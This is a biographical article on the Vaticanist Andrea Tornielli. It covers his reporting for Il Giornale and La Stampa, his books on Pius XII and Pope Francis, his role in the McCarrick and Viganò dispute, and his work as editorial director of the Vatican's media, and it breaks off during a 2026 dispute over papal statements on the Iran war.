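# Andrea Tornielli: from Vatican correspondent to editorial director of the Vatican's media

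## Newspaper career: Il Giornale, La Stampa and Vatican Insider

Andrea Tornielli (born 19 March 1964 in Chioggia, near Venice) is an Italian journalist who has spent most of his career writing about popes. He covered the Vatican for two national newspapers, Il Giornale and La Stampa, coordinated La Stampa's website Vatican Insider, and wrote dozens of books, including a book-length interview with Pope Francis. In December 2018, Francis put him in charge of the editorial line of the Vatican's media.

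### How a Vaticanist works

Newspapers often use "the Vatican" to mean several different things. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope. Vatican City is the small territory in Rome where the Holy See is based. The pope governs through a set of offices called the Roman Curia, whose departments are known as dicasteries. Many of the important ones were called congregations until a reform in 2022.

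A Vaticanist (*vaticanista* in Italian) is a journalist who specialises in covering the pope, the Vatican and the Church. The Holy See accredits correspondents, and some of them fly with the pope and question him on board. When Francis honoured two veteran Vaticanists in 2021, he greeted the assembled reporters as travelling companions whom he knew from aircraft corridors (Vatican, 2021). On these flights, one reporter sometimes asks a pool question on behalf of the rest. According to the Catholic Herald, the American Vaticanist John Allen stood up to ask Benedict XVI the first pool question in April 2008. Tornielli made such trips too, and had just flown to Albania with Francis when an American writer interviewed him for *Interview with Veteran Vaticanista on Pope Francis and His Predecessors* (Schiffer, 2014).

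Official access rarely reveals who is arguing with whom inside the Curia. To learn that, a Vaticanist needs sources who will talk on condition of anonymity, and finding them takes years. Allen's obituary, *John L. Allen Jr., Journalist with Inside Access to the Vatican, Dies*, describes a man who seemed to know everybody from the lowest functionaries to the popes. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of a source they can't identify. The Vatican also gives journalists major texts in advance, under embargo until the hour of release, but these sometimes leak. Religion News Service (2007) reported that in July 2007 the website Whispers in the Loggia obtained an advance copy of a papal decree and published details before the Vatican did.

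### From the Catholic press to the dailies

Tornielli earned a degree in the history of the Greek language from the University of Padua in 1987. He started in the Catholic press, writing for the weekly Il Sabato and then working at the monthly 30 Giorni from 1992 to 1996. In 1996 he moved to Il Giornale, a conservative daily for a general readership, and stayed for fifteen years, through the last nine years of John Paul II's papacy and the first six of Benedict XVI's. His subjects there included Curia politics, the liturgy and the record of Pius XII, pope during the Second World War.

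Tornielli joined La Stampa, a Turin daily, in 2011. Some accounts put the move in March, but the official biography in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 18.12.2018* (2018) gives April. Bordoni (2018) noted in *Pope makes new appointments at Vatican Media* that he was the paper's Vatican expert and a columnist, and also wrote a blog, Sacri Palazzi ("sacred palaces").

### Vatican Insider

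La Stampa launched Vatican Insider in Italian, English and Spanish on 23 June 2011, about two months after Tornielli joined the paper. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana carried the launch text the same day in *«Vatican Insider», portale che racconta la Chiesa* (2011). In it, the editors promised independent coverage without prejudice and exclusive news without inflated headlines. They wanted to reach a wide audience of non-specialists, so they planned to run articles explaining offices, rites and customs alongside the news.

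Most of Vatican Insider was free. A reserved area held investigations, interviews and other exclusive material for partner newspapers, and the editors moved these articles to the public homepage after 24 to 48 hours. The site was therefore partly a news agency, which may help explain why an Italian daily would pay to publish it in three languages.

Its regular writers included Tornielli, Giacomo Galeazzi and Marco Tosatti, all experienced Vaticanists. Allen previewed the launch in an article reposted in Opinionated Catholic's *Why the New Vatican Insider Media Site Is A Rather Big Deal* (2011). He thought the main attraction was that their work would appear regularly in English, though he was sympathetic to the project and had a piece in its first edition. Until then, English-speaking readers had mostly depended on bloggers who translated Tornielli's articles, sometimes within a day and sometimes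 only in part.

At the start, Mario Calabresi, La Stampa's editor, directed the site, and Paolo Mastrolilli and Marco Bardazzi, both former correspondents in the United States, ran the project. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, nevertheless credited Tornielli with opening the site. By 2014 he was its coordinator, and he continued to report for it as one of its main writers.

### The baptised Jewish children

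On 28 December 2004 the historian Alberto Melloni announced in Corriere della Sera, Il Giornale's larger Milan rival, the discovery of a Church document dated 23 October 1946 about Jewish children whom French Catholics had sheltered during the German occupation. The document barred the Church from handing baptised children to institutions that could not guarantee them a Christian education. Parents could have their children back provided the children had not been baptised. A closing note recorded Pius XII's approval.

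The Vatican was then considering Pius XII for beatification, the step before sainthood. As the historian Michael Marrus recounted in Commonweal in January 2006, the writer Daniel Goldhagen responded to the document by calling Pius a would-be kidnapper, while Peter Gumpel, the Jesuit promoting the beatification, doubted that the document was authentic.

Tornielli answered in Il Giornale on 11 January 2005 with the historian Matteo Luigi Napolitano. They published what Catholic Citizens describes as the full text, in contrast to Corriere's incomplete and poorly interpreted version. Dimitri Cavalli, a defender of Pius XII, laid out their findings in *Pius' children* (The American, 2006). The memorandum was genuine, but it came from the archives of the French Church. Someone at the nunciature in Paris, the pope's embassy, had drafted it from a letter dated 28 September 1946. Domenico Tardini,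 a senior papal diplomat, had written the letter to the nuncio, Angelo Roncalli, who later became Pope John XXIII. The memorandum differed from the letter on an important point. It ruled out returning baptised children even to their parents, whereas Tardini wrote that it would be "something else" if relatives asked for the children.

A second article, on 23 January, drew on Roncalli's then unpublished diaries for 1949–1953. In an interview in Zenit's *Nuncio's Writings Tell of No Controversy Over Jewish Children* (2005), Tornielli said that the diaries alluded to the subject only once. In February 1953 the French president had raised the case of the Finaly brothers, two orphans whose Jewish aunts were trying to recover them, and Roncalli noted that he "gave no importance" to it. Tornielli concluded that the episode was marginal.

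This was weak evidence. The diaries he used begin three years after the instruction, so the fact that they don't mention it proves little. The Finaly case was also a significant matter in Rome. Only a month before Roncalli's entry, the archbishop of Lyon had written to the pope for guidance on it, calling it extremely urgent.

That letter comes from Vatican archives that opened in 2020. Kertzer and Benedetti (2020), in *The Vatican’s Role in the Finaly Children’s Kidnapping Case*, used the same files to settle much of the older dispute. They confirm the chain of documents that Tornielli and Napolitano had traced, and add an earlier step. In March 1946 the Holy Office, the Curia department responsible for doctrine, ruled on Jewish children in Catholic care: "Those baptized cannot be given up." For children with relatives, it only referred to canon law. Pius XII approved the decision on 28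 March.

Tornielli had also told Zenit that the Church behaved with great humanity, and that Pius XII once ordered the immediate return of baptised children. He may have meant a case from November 1947 that Kertzer and Benedetti found, but it seems to differ from his account. The pope let two baptised boys return to their mother, with a reprimand for her, because the Church could not resist the greater force on her side.

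Tornielli and his co-author were right about where the document came from, and Marrus accepted their correction as early as 2006. But he read Tardini's letter as proof of a cautious, even grudging policy, and the archives support his reading better than Tornielli's. Kertzer and Benedetti note that Tornielli and his co-author had only limited access to the files when they researched their book.

### The return of the old Latin Mass

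In October 2006 Tornielli reported in *Il Giornale* that Benedict XVI was about to lift restrictions on the old Latin Mass, which the Church had largely replaced after the Second Vatican Council (1962–65). WDTPRS, a priest's blog, translated the whole article. Tornielli wrote that the decree lacked only the pope's signature and could appear before the end of the year. He said it would define the old Mass as an "extraordinary" rite beside the ordinary one, on the grounds that the Church had never abolished it, and that bishops would lose the power to refuse it.

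He also gave an unusually detailed history of the drafting. An early version required at least 100 worshippers to request the old Mass. The department in charge of worship, where the text met resistance, cut the number to 30 and removed references to liturgical abuses. He named two cardinals who had worked on the text but did not name a source.

Other news outlets also covered the story. Meichtry (2006), for Religion News Service, noted that the Associated Press had reported on the planned decree the day before, and that The Times of London believed the pope had already signed it. Il Giornale followed up on 1 November with a report of protests by French bishops. New Liturgical Movement's *Il Giornale on the Motu Proprio* (2006), though sympathetic to the old rite, complained that the newspaper did not indicate its sources.

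The year ended without a decree. In April 2007 Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone, the pope's secretary of state, confirmed to the French newspaper Le Figaro that the decree was on its way, as Vatican Radio (2007) reported. In June Tornielli wrote that Benedict had signed it, in an article that the traditionalist blog Rorate Caeli (2007) translated.

The pope issued the decree on 7 July 2007, nine months after Tornielli's October report. The Vatican's *Summorum Pontificum* (2007) matches the core of that report: the old missal is an extraordinary form of the Roman rite, the Church never abrogated it, and priests no longer need a bishop's permission to use it. Tornielli expected the decree about half a year too early, and he placed the pope's consultation of the cardinals in February 2006, while the decree dates it to 22 March. His story of the 100 and the 30 worshippers is harder to judge, since the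 final text sets no minimum number.

The outcome of a later scoop on the liturgy was less clear. On 22 August 2009, Tornielli reported that the Congregation for Divine Worship had sent Benedict proposals for more Latin in the Mass and for communion on the tongue. A Vatican spokesman replied that no institutional proposals existed to change the liturgical books, and Bertone called such reports "imaginary". According to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican watcher stands by accuracy of report on papal 'reform of the reform'*, Tornielli stood by his article, saying he had written about the beginning of work and blogs had turned this into imminent change. He said of his career, "I have made many mistakes and I will continue to make them," but insisted that this article was not one of them. Benedict resigned in 2013 without having revised the missal, which is consistent with both accounts.

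### Bergoglio and the question of distance

Tornielli first met Jorge Mario Bergoglio, then archbishop of Buenos Aires, in 2005. Marroni describes the close relationship that followed, with meetings, phone calls and letters, in *Francis, the Pope who went everywhere*. Other Rome journalists had similar ties. Lucio Brunelli, a television reporter, told Inside the Vatican in *An Interview With Lucio Brunelli* that he met the cardinal that October at the home of two colleagues.

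Tornielli's connection with Bergoglio led to an interview in Rome in February 2012, which La Stampa republished on 14 March 2013, the day after Bergoglio was elected Pope Francis (Tornielli, 2013). On election day, the Jesuit magazine America (2013) referred its readers to Vatican Insider for some of the most substantial coverage of the new pope's earlier speeches.

Critics later became suspicious of Tornielli's coverage of Bergoglio before the 2013 conclave. O'Reilly (2019), a blogger hostile to Francis, points out that Tornielli dined with Bergoglio on 27 February, the day the cardinal arrived in Rome. Three days later, an article by Tornielli on Vatican Insider opened with the sentence "Four years of Bergoglio would be enough to change things." On 12 March, after the conclave had begun, he named Bergoglio as one of three front-runners. A priest writing in the Catholic Herald that month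 called Tornielli an "oracle among vaticanologists" and wondered whether he had inside information. O'Reilly asked whether somebody had leaked him a count of promised votes. Part of that argument rested on an alleged second meeting on the eve of the conclave, but O'Reilly has since withdrawn the claim that it took place.

Little evidence supports the leak theory. Thavis, another Vaticanist, also wrote before the vote that the cardinals might turn to Bergoglio. The line about four years was circulating in Rome, and by O'Reilly's own account at least two cardinals used it with three different journalists. Tornielli also reported a deadlock in the conclave, which is hard to reconcile with an election that took five ballots.

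Access probably did affect his coverage in a more ordinary way. He knew Bergoglio and took him seriously as a candidate, and he gave prominence to a line that suited the cardinal's supporters. But a reporter with no friend among the candidates could have written his report of 10 March, *The Vatican must change* (Tornielli, 2013), which said that an unprecedented number of cardinals wanted the Curia reformed.

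After 2013, Tornielli's closeness to Pope Francis became harder to separate from his reporting. When the writer Mario Palmaro, a public critic of Francis, fell ill with cancer, Tornielli told the pope, who telephoned Palmaro soon afterwards. Telling the pope was kind, but few reporters are in a position to do that for the people they write about.

The sharpest complaints came in October 2016, when he and Galeazzi published an article in La Stampa on Catholics who were "anti-Francis but love Putin". They quoted several of the critics at length but grouped together people with very different objections to the pope. They included Asia News, whose editor, the priest Bernardo Cervellera, called the charge false and the article a blacklist, according to the Catholic Herald's *Pope’s ‘favourite journalist’ alleges opposition to Francis is linked to Vladimir Putin*. He added, "You can also betray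 a person with too much applause." Another Catholic writer, quoted in Inside the Vatican's *Andrea Tornielli*, called the piece "worthy of Pravda", the Soviet party newspaper.

Admirers of the old Mass had seen him differently under Benedict, when Rorate Caeli ranked him among the most respected religious journalists in Italy. News agencies stayed closer to that view. Catholic News Service's *Pope names Italian journalists to key posts in Vatican communications* still described him as a respected Vatican reporter when it covered his appointment in December 2018.

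## Books and interviews with Pope Francis

Tornielli wrote many books alongside his newspaper work. Navas González (2023) put the total at more than 50 in *Andrea Tornielli on what it's like to be the Pope's "voice"*, an interview for the Catholic website Aleteia. In 2006 alone, Tornielli published six, three of them with co-authors.

Many of Tornielli's books are biographies of popes, such as *Paolo VI. L'audacia di un papa* (2009) and *Pio IX. L'ultimo papa-re* (2011). From the start he also looked into apparitions, relics and reported miracles. *Il mistero delle lacrime* (1995) is about a statue of the Madonna near Rome that people said had wept, and *Sindone* (2010) is about the Turin Shroud, the cloth that many Catholics believe wrapped the body of Jesus. Other books deal with Church controversies. In *Attacco a Ratzinger* (2010), Tornielli and Paolo Rodari, a fellow Vaticanist, examined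 the accusations and scandals that had troubled Benedict XVI. A few books fit none of these groups, including a 1996 profile of the serial killer known as the Monster of Florence.

He returned most stubbornly to the conduct of Pius XII during the Holocaust.

### Defending Pius XII

In *Pio XII. Il Papa degli ebrei* ("the pope of the Jews", 2001), Tornielli argued that Pius XII avoided denouncing Hitler publicly because he wanted to save as many lives as possible. His main example was the Netherlands, where the Germans persecuted Jews more harshly after the Catholic bishops protested in 1942. He argued that discretion left papal diplomats free to help people behind the scenes.

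Tornielli set out his evidence in an interview reprinted in Zenit's *Knew That a Protest Would Cost Lives, Says Book* (2001). He pointed to Pius XII's wartime radio messages and to the priest Pirro Scavizzi, whom Pius reportedly told that a protest would worsen the persecution of the Jews. He also described a strong condemnation of Nazism that Pius wrote in 1942 and burned in the kitchen after hearing the news from Holland. No text survives, so the story depends on witnesses, including the pope's housekeeper and his private secretary.

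Tornielli used an estimate by Pinchas Lapide, a former Israeli consul in Milan, that about 850,000 Jews were saved. Defenders' figures differ by almost 250,000, which suggests that nobody has made an actual count. The chairman of a debate on the book quoted Lapide as giving a range of 700,000 to 860,000, while an author interviewed in Vatican News' *What the Vatican and Pius XII knew about the Holocaust* (2023) credited Pius XII's diplomacy with saving 947,000.

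At that debate, transcribed in Centro Culturale di Milano's *Pio XII, il papa degli ebrei* (2001), Tornielli complained that critics ignored the thanks Jewish leaders gave Pius after the war. He also asked why people praised Paul VI's restraint towards communist governments but condemned Pius for the same restraint towards the Nazis. In 1965 Paul had given the same reason for restraint, that he did not want to provoke worse evils.

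Sergio Romano, a historian and former ambassador, accepted that Pius had helped Jews and earned their thanks, but he explained the silence differently. He said the Church had considered itself at war with Bolshevism since 1917. Pius kept to that priority, much as the Allies kept to theirs when they declined to bomb Auschwitz, and in some cases he used silence to help the Church survive. Romano added that even Mario Cervi, who wrote the preface to Tornielli's book, conceded that Pius had sometimes been silent.

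Tornielli's 2007 biography of Pius has stronger evidence. SIR's *In the dark night of Europe* quotes from the biography's account of an audience in May 1940, when Pius told the Italian ambassador that he ought to speak "words of fire" about Poland. Pius said he held back only because speaking would make the victims' situation worse. This supports Tornielli's view of the pope's motive, but Pius was talking about occupied Poland, before the Germans began the systematic extermination of the Jews. At the book's launch in Rome, Cardinal Bertone, the secretary of state, attacked the "black legend" about Pius, a phrase Tornielli had used in 2001.

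Historians' main objection is that Pius never clearly denounced the extermination, even when he knew about it. David Kertzer makes this charge in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Tornielli's answer depends on what would have happened if Pius had spoken out, which nobody can know. In *Pio XII "ponte" tra due epoche*, written for L'Osservatore Romano in 2019, he agreed that Pius still needed to be studied thoroughly and said that the opening of the archives would make this easier.

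The archives opened on 2 March 2020 and closed a week later because of the pandemic. Religion News Service's *Wartime Vatican archive shows how much Pius knew about the Holocaust* reported that German researchers had already found evidence that Pius knew of the killing and kept it from the US government. Hubert Wolf, a priest and historian, was among the first to see the files. Pius's defenders called his claims exaggerated, according to National Catholic Register's *Almost-Forgotten Gem of 2020*.

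Later discoveries leave little doubt about what the Vatican knew. In a letter of 14 December 1942, described in America (2023), the German Jesuit Lothar König told the pope's secretary, Robert Leiber, that the Germans were gassing up to 6,000 Poles and Jews a day in occupied Poland. Leiber filed the letter in the pope's private archive, Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2025) reported, though defenders of Pius say that König asked for secrecy and that nobody can prove Leiber showed Pius the letter. The pope and his officials had also received regular reports since autumn 1941, according to the historian Suzanne Brown-Fleming, quoted in National Catholic Register's *Pope Pius XII's Role During World War II Discussed Anew*.

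The evidence on rescue is more mixed. In *The Pope at War*, Kertzer argues that the Vatican worked hardest to save Jewish converts and the children of mixed marriages, according to America (2022). He portrays Pius as timid rather than antisemitic. But the files contain around 10,000 petitions from Jews across Europe, and Neue Zürcher Zeitung notes that the pope and the Church quite often tried to help.

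Tornielli never argued that Pius was ignorant, so these discoveries don't refute him directly, but they make Pius's silence harder to defend. If Kertzer is right about the converts, "the pope of the Jews" is a poor title.

### The first books on Francis

Tornielli interviewed Bergoglio in 2012 and published a biography of him within weeks of the 2013 conclave. It appeared in English as *Francis: Pope of a New World*. His publishers billed it as the first biography of the pope, and it came out in sixteen languages, according to an author note on the bookseller Fishpond's website. The New Republic's *What Does Mercy Mean to Pope Francis?* later described it as a kind of primer.

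In December 2013, Tornielli interviewed Francis for La Stampa. Some American conservatives had called the pope's economic views Marxist. Francis replied that Marxist ideology was wrong, but that he had known many Marxists who were good people.

*This Economy Kills* (2015), which Tornielli wrote with his colleague Giacomo Galeazzi, took up the same dispute. It defended Francis by comparing his statements with the Social Doctrine of the Church, the Catholic teaching on work, property, politics, peace and the common good. The book ends with an interview Francis gave them in October 2014. Tornielli still made this argument in 2023, when he told Navas González that attention to the poor comes from the Gospel, not Marxism, and cited a homily by St John Chrysostom. The argument is a good answer to people who thought Francis had invented a doctrine, but it doesn't show that he was right about how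 markets affect the poor.

### The Name of God Is Mercy

After Francis proclaimed a Holy Year of Mercy, to begin in December 2015, Tornielli proposed a book-length interview devoted to mercy. They met at the pope's residence in July 2015, soon after Francis returned from Latin America. Tornielli explains in the preface that he sent topics and questions in advance and recorded the conversation. Francis read the text before publication. He had said that healing requires only a small step towards God, and he asked to add that even the desire to take that step is enough.

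The interview fills about two-thirds of the book, and the rest is the document in which Francis announced the Holy Year. In its review of *The Name of God Is Mercy*, Publishers Weekly noted that some questions could come from a catechism ("Why are we sinners?"), while others draw out the pope's memories as a pastor. Tornielli mostly asked Francis to explain his thinking rather than defend disputed decisions.

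In extracts published by Vatican Radio (2016), Francis says that the Church condemns sin because it has to tell the truth, but embraces the sinner who recognises himself as one. He says God forgives someone who falls again and again, provided that he admits he needs mercy. Francis uses "corruption" for the state of a person who no longer feels that need, justifies himself and leads a double life. A great sinner may never become corrupt, because corruption does not depend on the number of sins.

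Francis begins his account of confession with his own experience. On 21 September 1953, the teenage Jorge Bergoglio confessed to Carlos Duarte Ibarra, a priest who had come to Buenos Aires for leukaemia treatment, and felt that God had welcomed him. Ibarra died the following year, and Bergoglio went home from the funeral and cried for much of the night. He later connected the experience with his motto, *miserando atque eligendo*, which comes from the monk Bede's homily on Jesus calling the tax collector Matthew. Francis translates *miserando* as "mercying", a verb he made up to describe what Jesus was doing when he chose Matthew.

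Publishers released *The Name of God Is Mercy* in 86 countries on 12 January 2016, and it became a New York Times bestseller. Most reviewers liked it. Michiko Kakutani of the New York Times praised the pope's forthrightness in a review quoted by Penguin Random House. The New Republic called Tornielli an "enthusiastic chronicler" of the papacy, but found this book more contemplative than his earlier ones.

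In *The Name of God is Mercy*, Catherine Pepinster (2016), then editor of the Catholic weekly The Tablet, welcomed the book but said that a test would come when Francis responded to two meetings of bishops on the family, which had discussed divorced and remarried Catholics and gay people. He responded that April in *Amoris laetitia*, which opened a way to communion for some remarried Catholics, and four cardinals publicly challenged him to clarify it. The interview had mostly avoided that dispute. Tornielli wrote at the start that he did not want to add to a media debate that felt like a match between rival fans.

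Tornielli again mixed his own writing with the pope's words in *The Life of Jesus*, his latest book when he spoke to Navas González in 2023. He imagined scenes from the Gospels, quoted the Gospel text and added short comments by Francis.

### Viganò's accusations

In 2018 Tornielli joined the dispute himself. That August, Archbishop Carlo Maria Viganò, nuncio in Washington from 2011 to 2016, released an 11-page statement calling on Francis to resign over the case of Theodore McCarrick, a retired archbishop of Washington. Francis had barred McCarrick from public ministry in June, after the archdiocese of New York found that he had been credibly accused of abusing a minor.

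According to National Catholic Register's *Ex-Nuncio Accuses Pope Francis of Failing to Act on McCarrick's Abuse*, Viganò said that Benedict XVI had imposed sanctions on McCarrick in about 2009 or 2010, barring him from travel, lectures and public Masses. He said he had told Francis this in person on 23 June 2013, and that Francis ignored the sanctions and made McCarrick a trusted adviser on the choice of American bishops. People other than the pope's enemies also took the statement seriously. Altieri (2018), in *If Viganò's "Testimony" is true, Pope Francis has failed his own test*, admitted that it had flaws but found it detailed and devastating.

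Tornielli and Gianni Valente, another experienced Vatican journalist, answered with *Il giorno del giudizio* ("the day of judgement"), published on 6 November. They turned attention to 2000, when John Paul II chose McCarrick for Washington. Viganò had suggested that the pope was too ill to have made the decision and blamed Cardinal Angelo Sodano, then secretary of state. Tornielli and Valente replied that John Paul had travelled to Egypt and the Holy Land that year. According to *America*, an anonymous Vatican source told them that Sodano and Cardinal Giovanni Battista Re had opposed the appointment, and that the pope's inner circle had pushed it through. They also reported that Cardinal John O'Connor of New York had warned Rome about McCarrick in 1999.

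The Tablet's *New book throws light on Viganò and McCarrick* (2018) sets out the book's defence of Francis. McCarrick had ignored Benedict's restrictions while Benedict was still pope, and Viganò had done nothing to enforce them. As nuncio, Viganò invited McCarrick to receptions and in 2012 called him "much loved by us all" at a gala dinner. Francis never gave McCarrick an official role. Viganò had also reported McCarrick saying he was going to China, but McCarrick had not said that the pope was sending him. By then Viganò had conceded in a letter that Benedict's restrictions were "not technically 'sanctions'".

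The authors were equally interested in Viganò's supporters and devoted a chapter, "The American Schism", to the two dozen US bishops who praised him. In a Vatican Insider article, Tornielli and Valente (2018) also objected to Catholic websites that blamed homosexuality for the crisis, though they accepted that many of the abused minors were adolescents.

La Voce di New York's *Dietro alle accuse di insabbiamento del caso McCarrick contro Papa Francesco* (2019) praised the authors for rebutting the accusations one by one. The theologian Massimo Faggioli, in Commonweal, was also sympathetic, and observed that through the authors "we hear what Rome has to say". This is also a limitation, because some of their most important claims came from unnamed people connected with the Vatican, whose motives readers could not judge.

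### What the McCarrick report found

Two years later, in November 2020, the Holy See (2020) published a 449-page report on McCarrick that made it possible to check those claims against the Vatican's files. Investigators from the Secretariat of State had searched the archives and interviewed more than 90 people for the report.

Much of the book is accurate. O'Connor did write a letter of warning, dated 28 October 1999, and John Paul II did make the decision himself. He first turned McCarrick down, as Re had advised, but changed his mind after McCarrick wrote to Stanisław Dziwisz, the pope's secretary, denying that he had ever had sexual relations with anyone. Three of the four New Jersey bishops the nuncio consulted had also given Rome inaccurate and incomplete information.

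Tornielli and Valente had conceded too much to Viganò about the restrictions on McCarrick. They described a ban on travel, lectures and public Masses, and dated Benedict's instructions to 2007. The investigators found that McCarrick had received only "indications" that he should keep a lower profile, orally in 2006 and in writing in 2008. Benedict approved this approach, but the indications did not carry his explicit authority or forbid public ministry.

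Viganò wrote memoranda about McCarrick in 2006 and 2008 and suggested a formal process to establish the truth. But the investigators concluded that when the Congregation for Bishops told him to look into a priest's complaint in 2012, he did not take the steps it requested. They found no record to support his account of the 2013 conversation with Francis, and sharply conflicting evidence about what he had said. His most serious charge is therefore unproven but not disproved. Il Regno (2026) goes further and treats his accusations against the pope as baseless. It also notes that the Church has since excommunicated him.

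The report also established that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, and Archbishop Angelo Becciu, another senior official, had mentioned McCarrick's activities and the earlier indications to Francis. Francis had heard rumours of misconduct with adults, believed that John Paul had examined and rejected them, and changed nothing. PBS's *Vatican investigation finds Pope John Paul II, other leaders downplayed or dismissed* said the findings "largely gave Francis a pass". Inside the Vatican's *The McCarrick Report Is Published* accused the investigators of scapegoating others, including Viganò. Some suspicion was reasonable, since a department that answered to Francis had investigated his conduct.

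### Writing about a pope he knew

Francis gave Tornielli a lot of time, and an author who wants a pope's time has good reason not to annoy him. Francis also had the chance to correct Tornielli's text. He appointed Tornielli to a senior post in the Vatican's media six weeks after *Il giorno del giudizio*, which Tornielli co-wrote, came out.

The mercy book is fairly easy to defend because its cover names Francis as the author, so few readers would mistake it for an investigation. Tornielli was also defending popes before he got to know one. He had defended Pius XII since 2001, and Pius, who died in 1958, could not reward him for it. This suggests that he wrote out of conviction, though he could still be partial. In *Il giorno del giudizio* he also laid much of the blame on John Paul II, by then a saint, although doing so happened to help Francis.

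Tornielli says he puts the facts first. He told Catholic News Service that a full account of the facts was the most important step in the McCarrick case, and after his appointment he told Vatican media that journalism that gives facts before comment was needed, as O'Connell (2018) reported.

The official summary of the McCarrick report tests that principle, because Tornielli wrote it himself. In *The McCarrick Report*, he is frank about the mistakes made under John Paul II and fair about Viganò's early warnings. But he leaves out the alleged conversation of June 2013, on which Viganò's case against Francis depended. He also reports, correctly, that Francis had not lifted the restrictions, but omits that Parolin and Becciu had raised them with the pope. The investigators included both omitted points in their own executive summary.

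## Editorial director of the Vatican's media since 2018

Tornielli's post grew out of Francis's attempt to merge the Holy See's media into one organisation. Before 2015 they worked separately. The Vatican had a daily newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, a publishing house and a Jesuit-run radio station, but only the Holy See Press Office issued official statements. Foreign readers often missed the difference. Charles Collins, who worked at Vatican Radio from 2001 to 2017 and now edits a Catholic news site, recalls in Crux (2026) that papers abroad could report a negative film review in L'Osservatore as a papal condemnation.

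The old system was also expensive. Vatican Radio broadcast in dozens of languages and needed hundreds of employees, while audiences were leaving print and radio for digital media. On 27 June 2015 Francis created a Secretariat for Communication, later renamed the Dicastery for Communication, which took over the work of nine existing media bodies. Its first prefect was Dario Edoardo Viganò, a priest who ran the Vatican Television Center (O'Connell, 2015), not Carlo Maria Viganò, the archbishop who later accused Francis over McCarrick. In *La comunicazione della Santa Sede*, Tornielli names Fides, the news agency of the department for evangelisation, as the only outlet that stayed outside the new department.

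### An empty post

The merger had a difficult start. Francis told the department in May 2017 that reform required some "good, soft violence". In March 2018, Viganò quoted selectively from a letter by Benedict XVI and released a photograph of it doctored to conceal what he had left out. He resigned as prefect on 21 March. In July, Francis replaced him with Paolo Ruffini, who had led the Italian bishops' broadcaster. According to the Associated Press' *Pope shakes up Vatican communications operations* (2018), Ruffini was the first layman to head a Holy See department.

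The department's 2016 statute had provided for an editorial director, but nobody had held the post. CNA's *Italian journalists named to leading positions in Vatican communications* (2018) explains that Viganò had done the work unofficially while he was prefect. He had therefore been directing what the Vatican's media published while also reorganising them.

Francis appointed Tornielli editorial director of the Vatican's media on 18 December 2018. On the same day he made Andrea Monda, a writer and teacher of religion, editor of L'Osservatore Romano. Monda replaced Giovanni Maria Vian, a Church historian who had edited the paper since 2007, broadened its cultural coverage and launched a monthly magazine for women. The Holy See Press Office announced that Vian would become director emeritus.

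L'Osservatore had tried to keep some editorial independence during the merger. Ruffini called the paper one of the pillars of Vatican communication, but expected it to take a growing part in the common system. O'Connell reported that Monda wanted it to be the "paper of ideas" that Paul VI had asked for.

The director and deputy director of the press office, Greg Burke and Paloma García Ovejero, also resigned before the end of the year. Alessandro Gisotti, a journalist who had long worked inside the institution, ran the office until Matteo Bruni took over in July 2019. While Gisotti was in charge, sources in the department told the Catholic Herald that managers had already announced another round of major cuts.

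### What the editorial director does

The statute gives the editorial director three duties, which CNA listed when Tornielli took the job. He coordinates the editorial line of the Vatican's media, leads the development of new forms of media, and oversees the integration of the older outlets with the digital ones.

The department's statute establishes five equal directorates: general affairs, editorial, the press office, technology, and a theological and pastoral one (Vatican, 2016). Each answers directly to the prefect and to the secretary, the department's second-in-command, so Tornielli has no authority over Bruni, who remains the Holy See's official spokesman. The pope appoints each director for five years on the prefect's proposal. Tornielli's first term ended in December 2023, and he stayed on.

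The Vatican's *Dicastero per la Comunicazione*, an official list of the department's staff, lists three deputies to Tornielli: Sergio Centofanti, Gisotti and Massimiliano Menichetti. Menichetti, who had spent more than twenty years at Vatican Radio, also runs Vatican Radio – Vatican News, the combined radio and web operation. Francis gave him both jobs in July 2024, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2024). Monda is listed directly after the deputies, under his own title. L'Osservatore thus has its own editor, although Tornielli is responsible for coordinating the editorial line of all Vatican media.

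In a 2023 interview with Navas González, Tornielli said that about 240 journalists from 69 countries were working under his editorial direction, in 51 languages. The headline called him the pope's "voice", and the introduction wrongly described him as head of the whole dicastery, which was Ruffini's job. Tornielli described a more modest role. When Navas González suggested that it must be hard to control the words of such a spontaneous pope, he replied, "It's not a job of control." He said Francis communicated well by himself and didn't need interpreters.

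Tornielli compared the work to the beating of a heart. His journalists send out the pope's words, translated into as many languages as possible, and take in news from Catholic communities around the world. He also said that this was no time for "wars and cultural battles". He had taken part in a few such battles as a newspaper reporter.

This is believable as a description of his dealings with Francis, since nobody in the department could have stopped the pope from giving interviews. But coordinating an editorial line means exercising some control over what 240 journalists publish, and he did not mention that part of the job in his answer.

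### Reading a signed editorial

Tornielli also writes editorials for Vatican News under his own name. They are not part of the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, so no Catholic has to accept them. They are also not official statements of the Holy See, which come from the press office.

People who follow the Vatican are used to finer distinctions than "official" and "unofficial". Before the merger, Collins writes, an article in L'Osservatore "had weight" though it was not official. A remark to a Vatican Radio reporter counted for more than one to The Guardian, but was still only a comment. Cardinal Walter Kasper, who led the Vatican's work on Christian unity from 2001 to 2010, used these differences expertly.

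A Tornielli editorial has something like the weight of the old L'Osservatore articles. Because he signs it, the pope can let him take the blame if it goes wrong. But the pope also appointed him, and the editorial appears on the Holy See's news site, so journalists have good reason to treat it as a clue to what his superiors think. Some go further. Catholic Culture's *Vatican spokesman warns against 'exaggeration' of Pope's role as head of state*, for example, calls him the Vatican's spokesman, which is Bruni's job.

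### "The Pope always speaks as a Shepherd"

That headline was about an editorial of 13 July 2026, which followed a dispute over the US and Israeli war against Iran. On 6 June, Leo XIV had told reporters on a flight to Spain that the conflict did not meet the criteria for a just war, the traditional Christian conditions for using force. Brian Burch, the US ambassador to the Holy See, offered a way around this judgment in an interview that The New York Times published online on 9 July.

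Burch said that Leo opposed the war as sovereign of the Holy See, "coequal with world leaders", and not as leader of the Catholic Church. Burch also argued that just-war doctrine leaves the decision to governments, and that the pope cannot have enough information to make it for them.

The first argument matters a great deal to Catholics in the US government. *A Shepherd, Not a Head of State* (Holquin, 2026), a commentary by a retired American priest, explains that if Leo speaks about Iran only as a head of state, a Catholic vice president can treat his words like a statement from any other foreign government.

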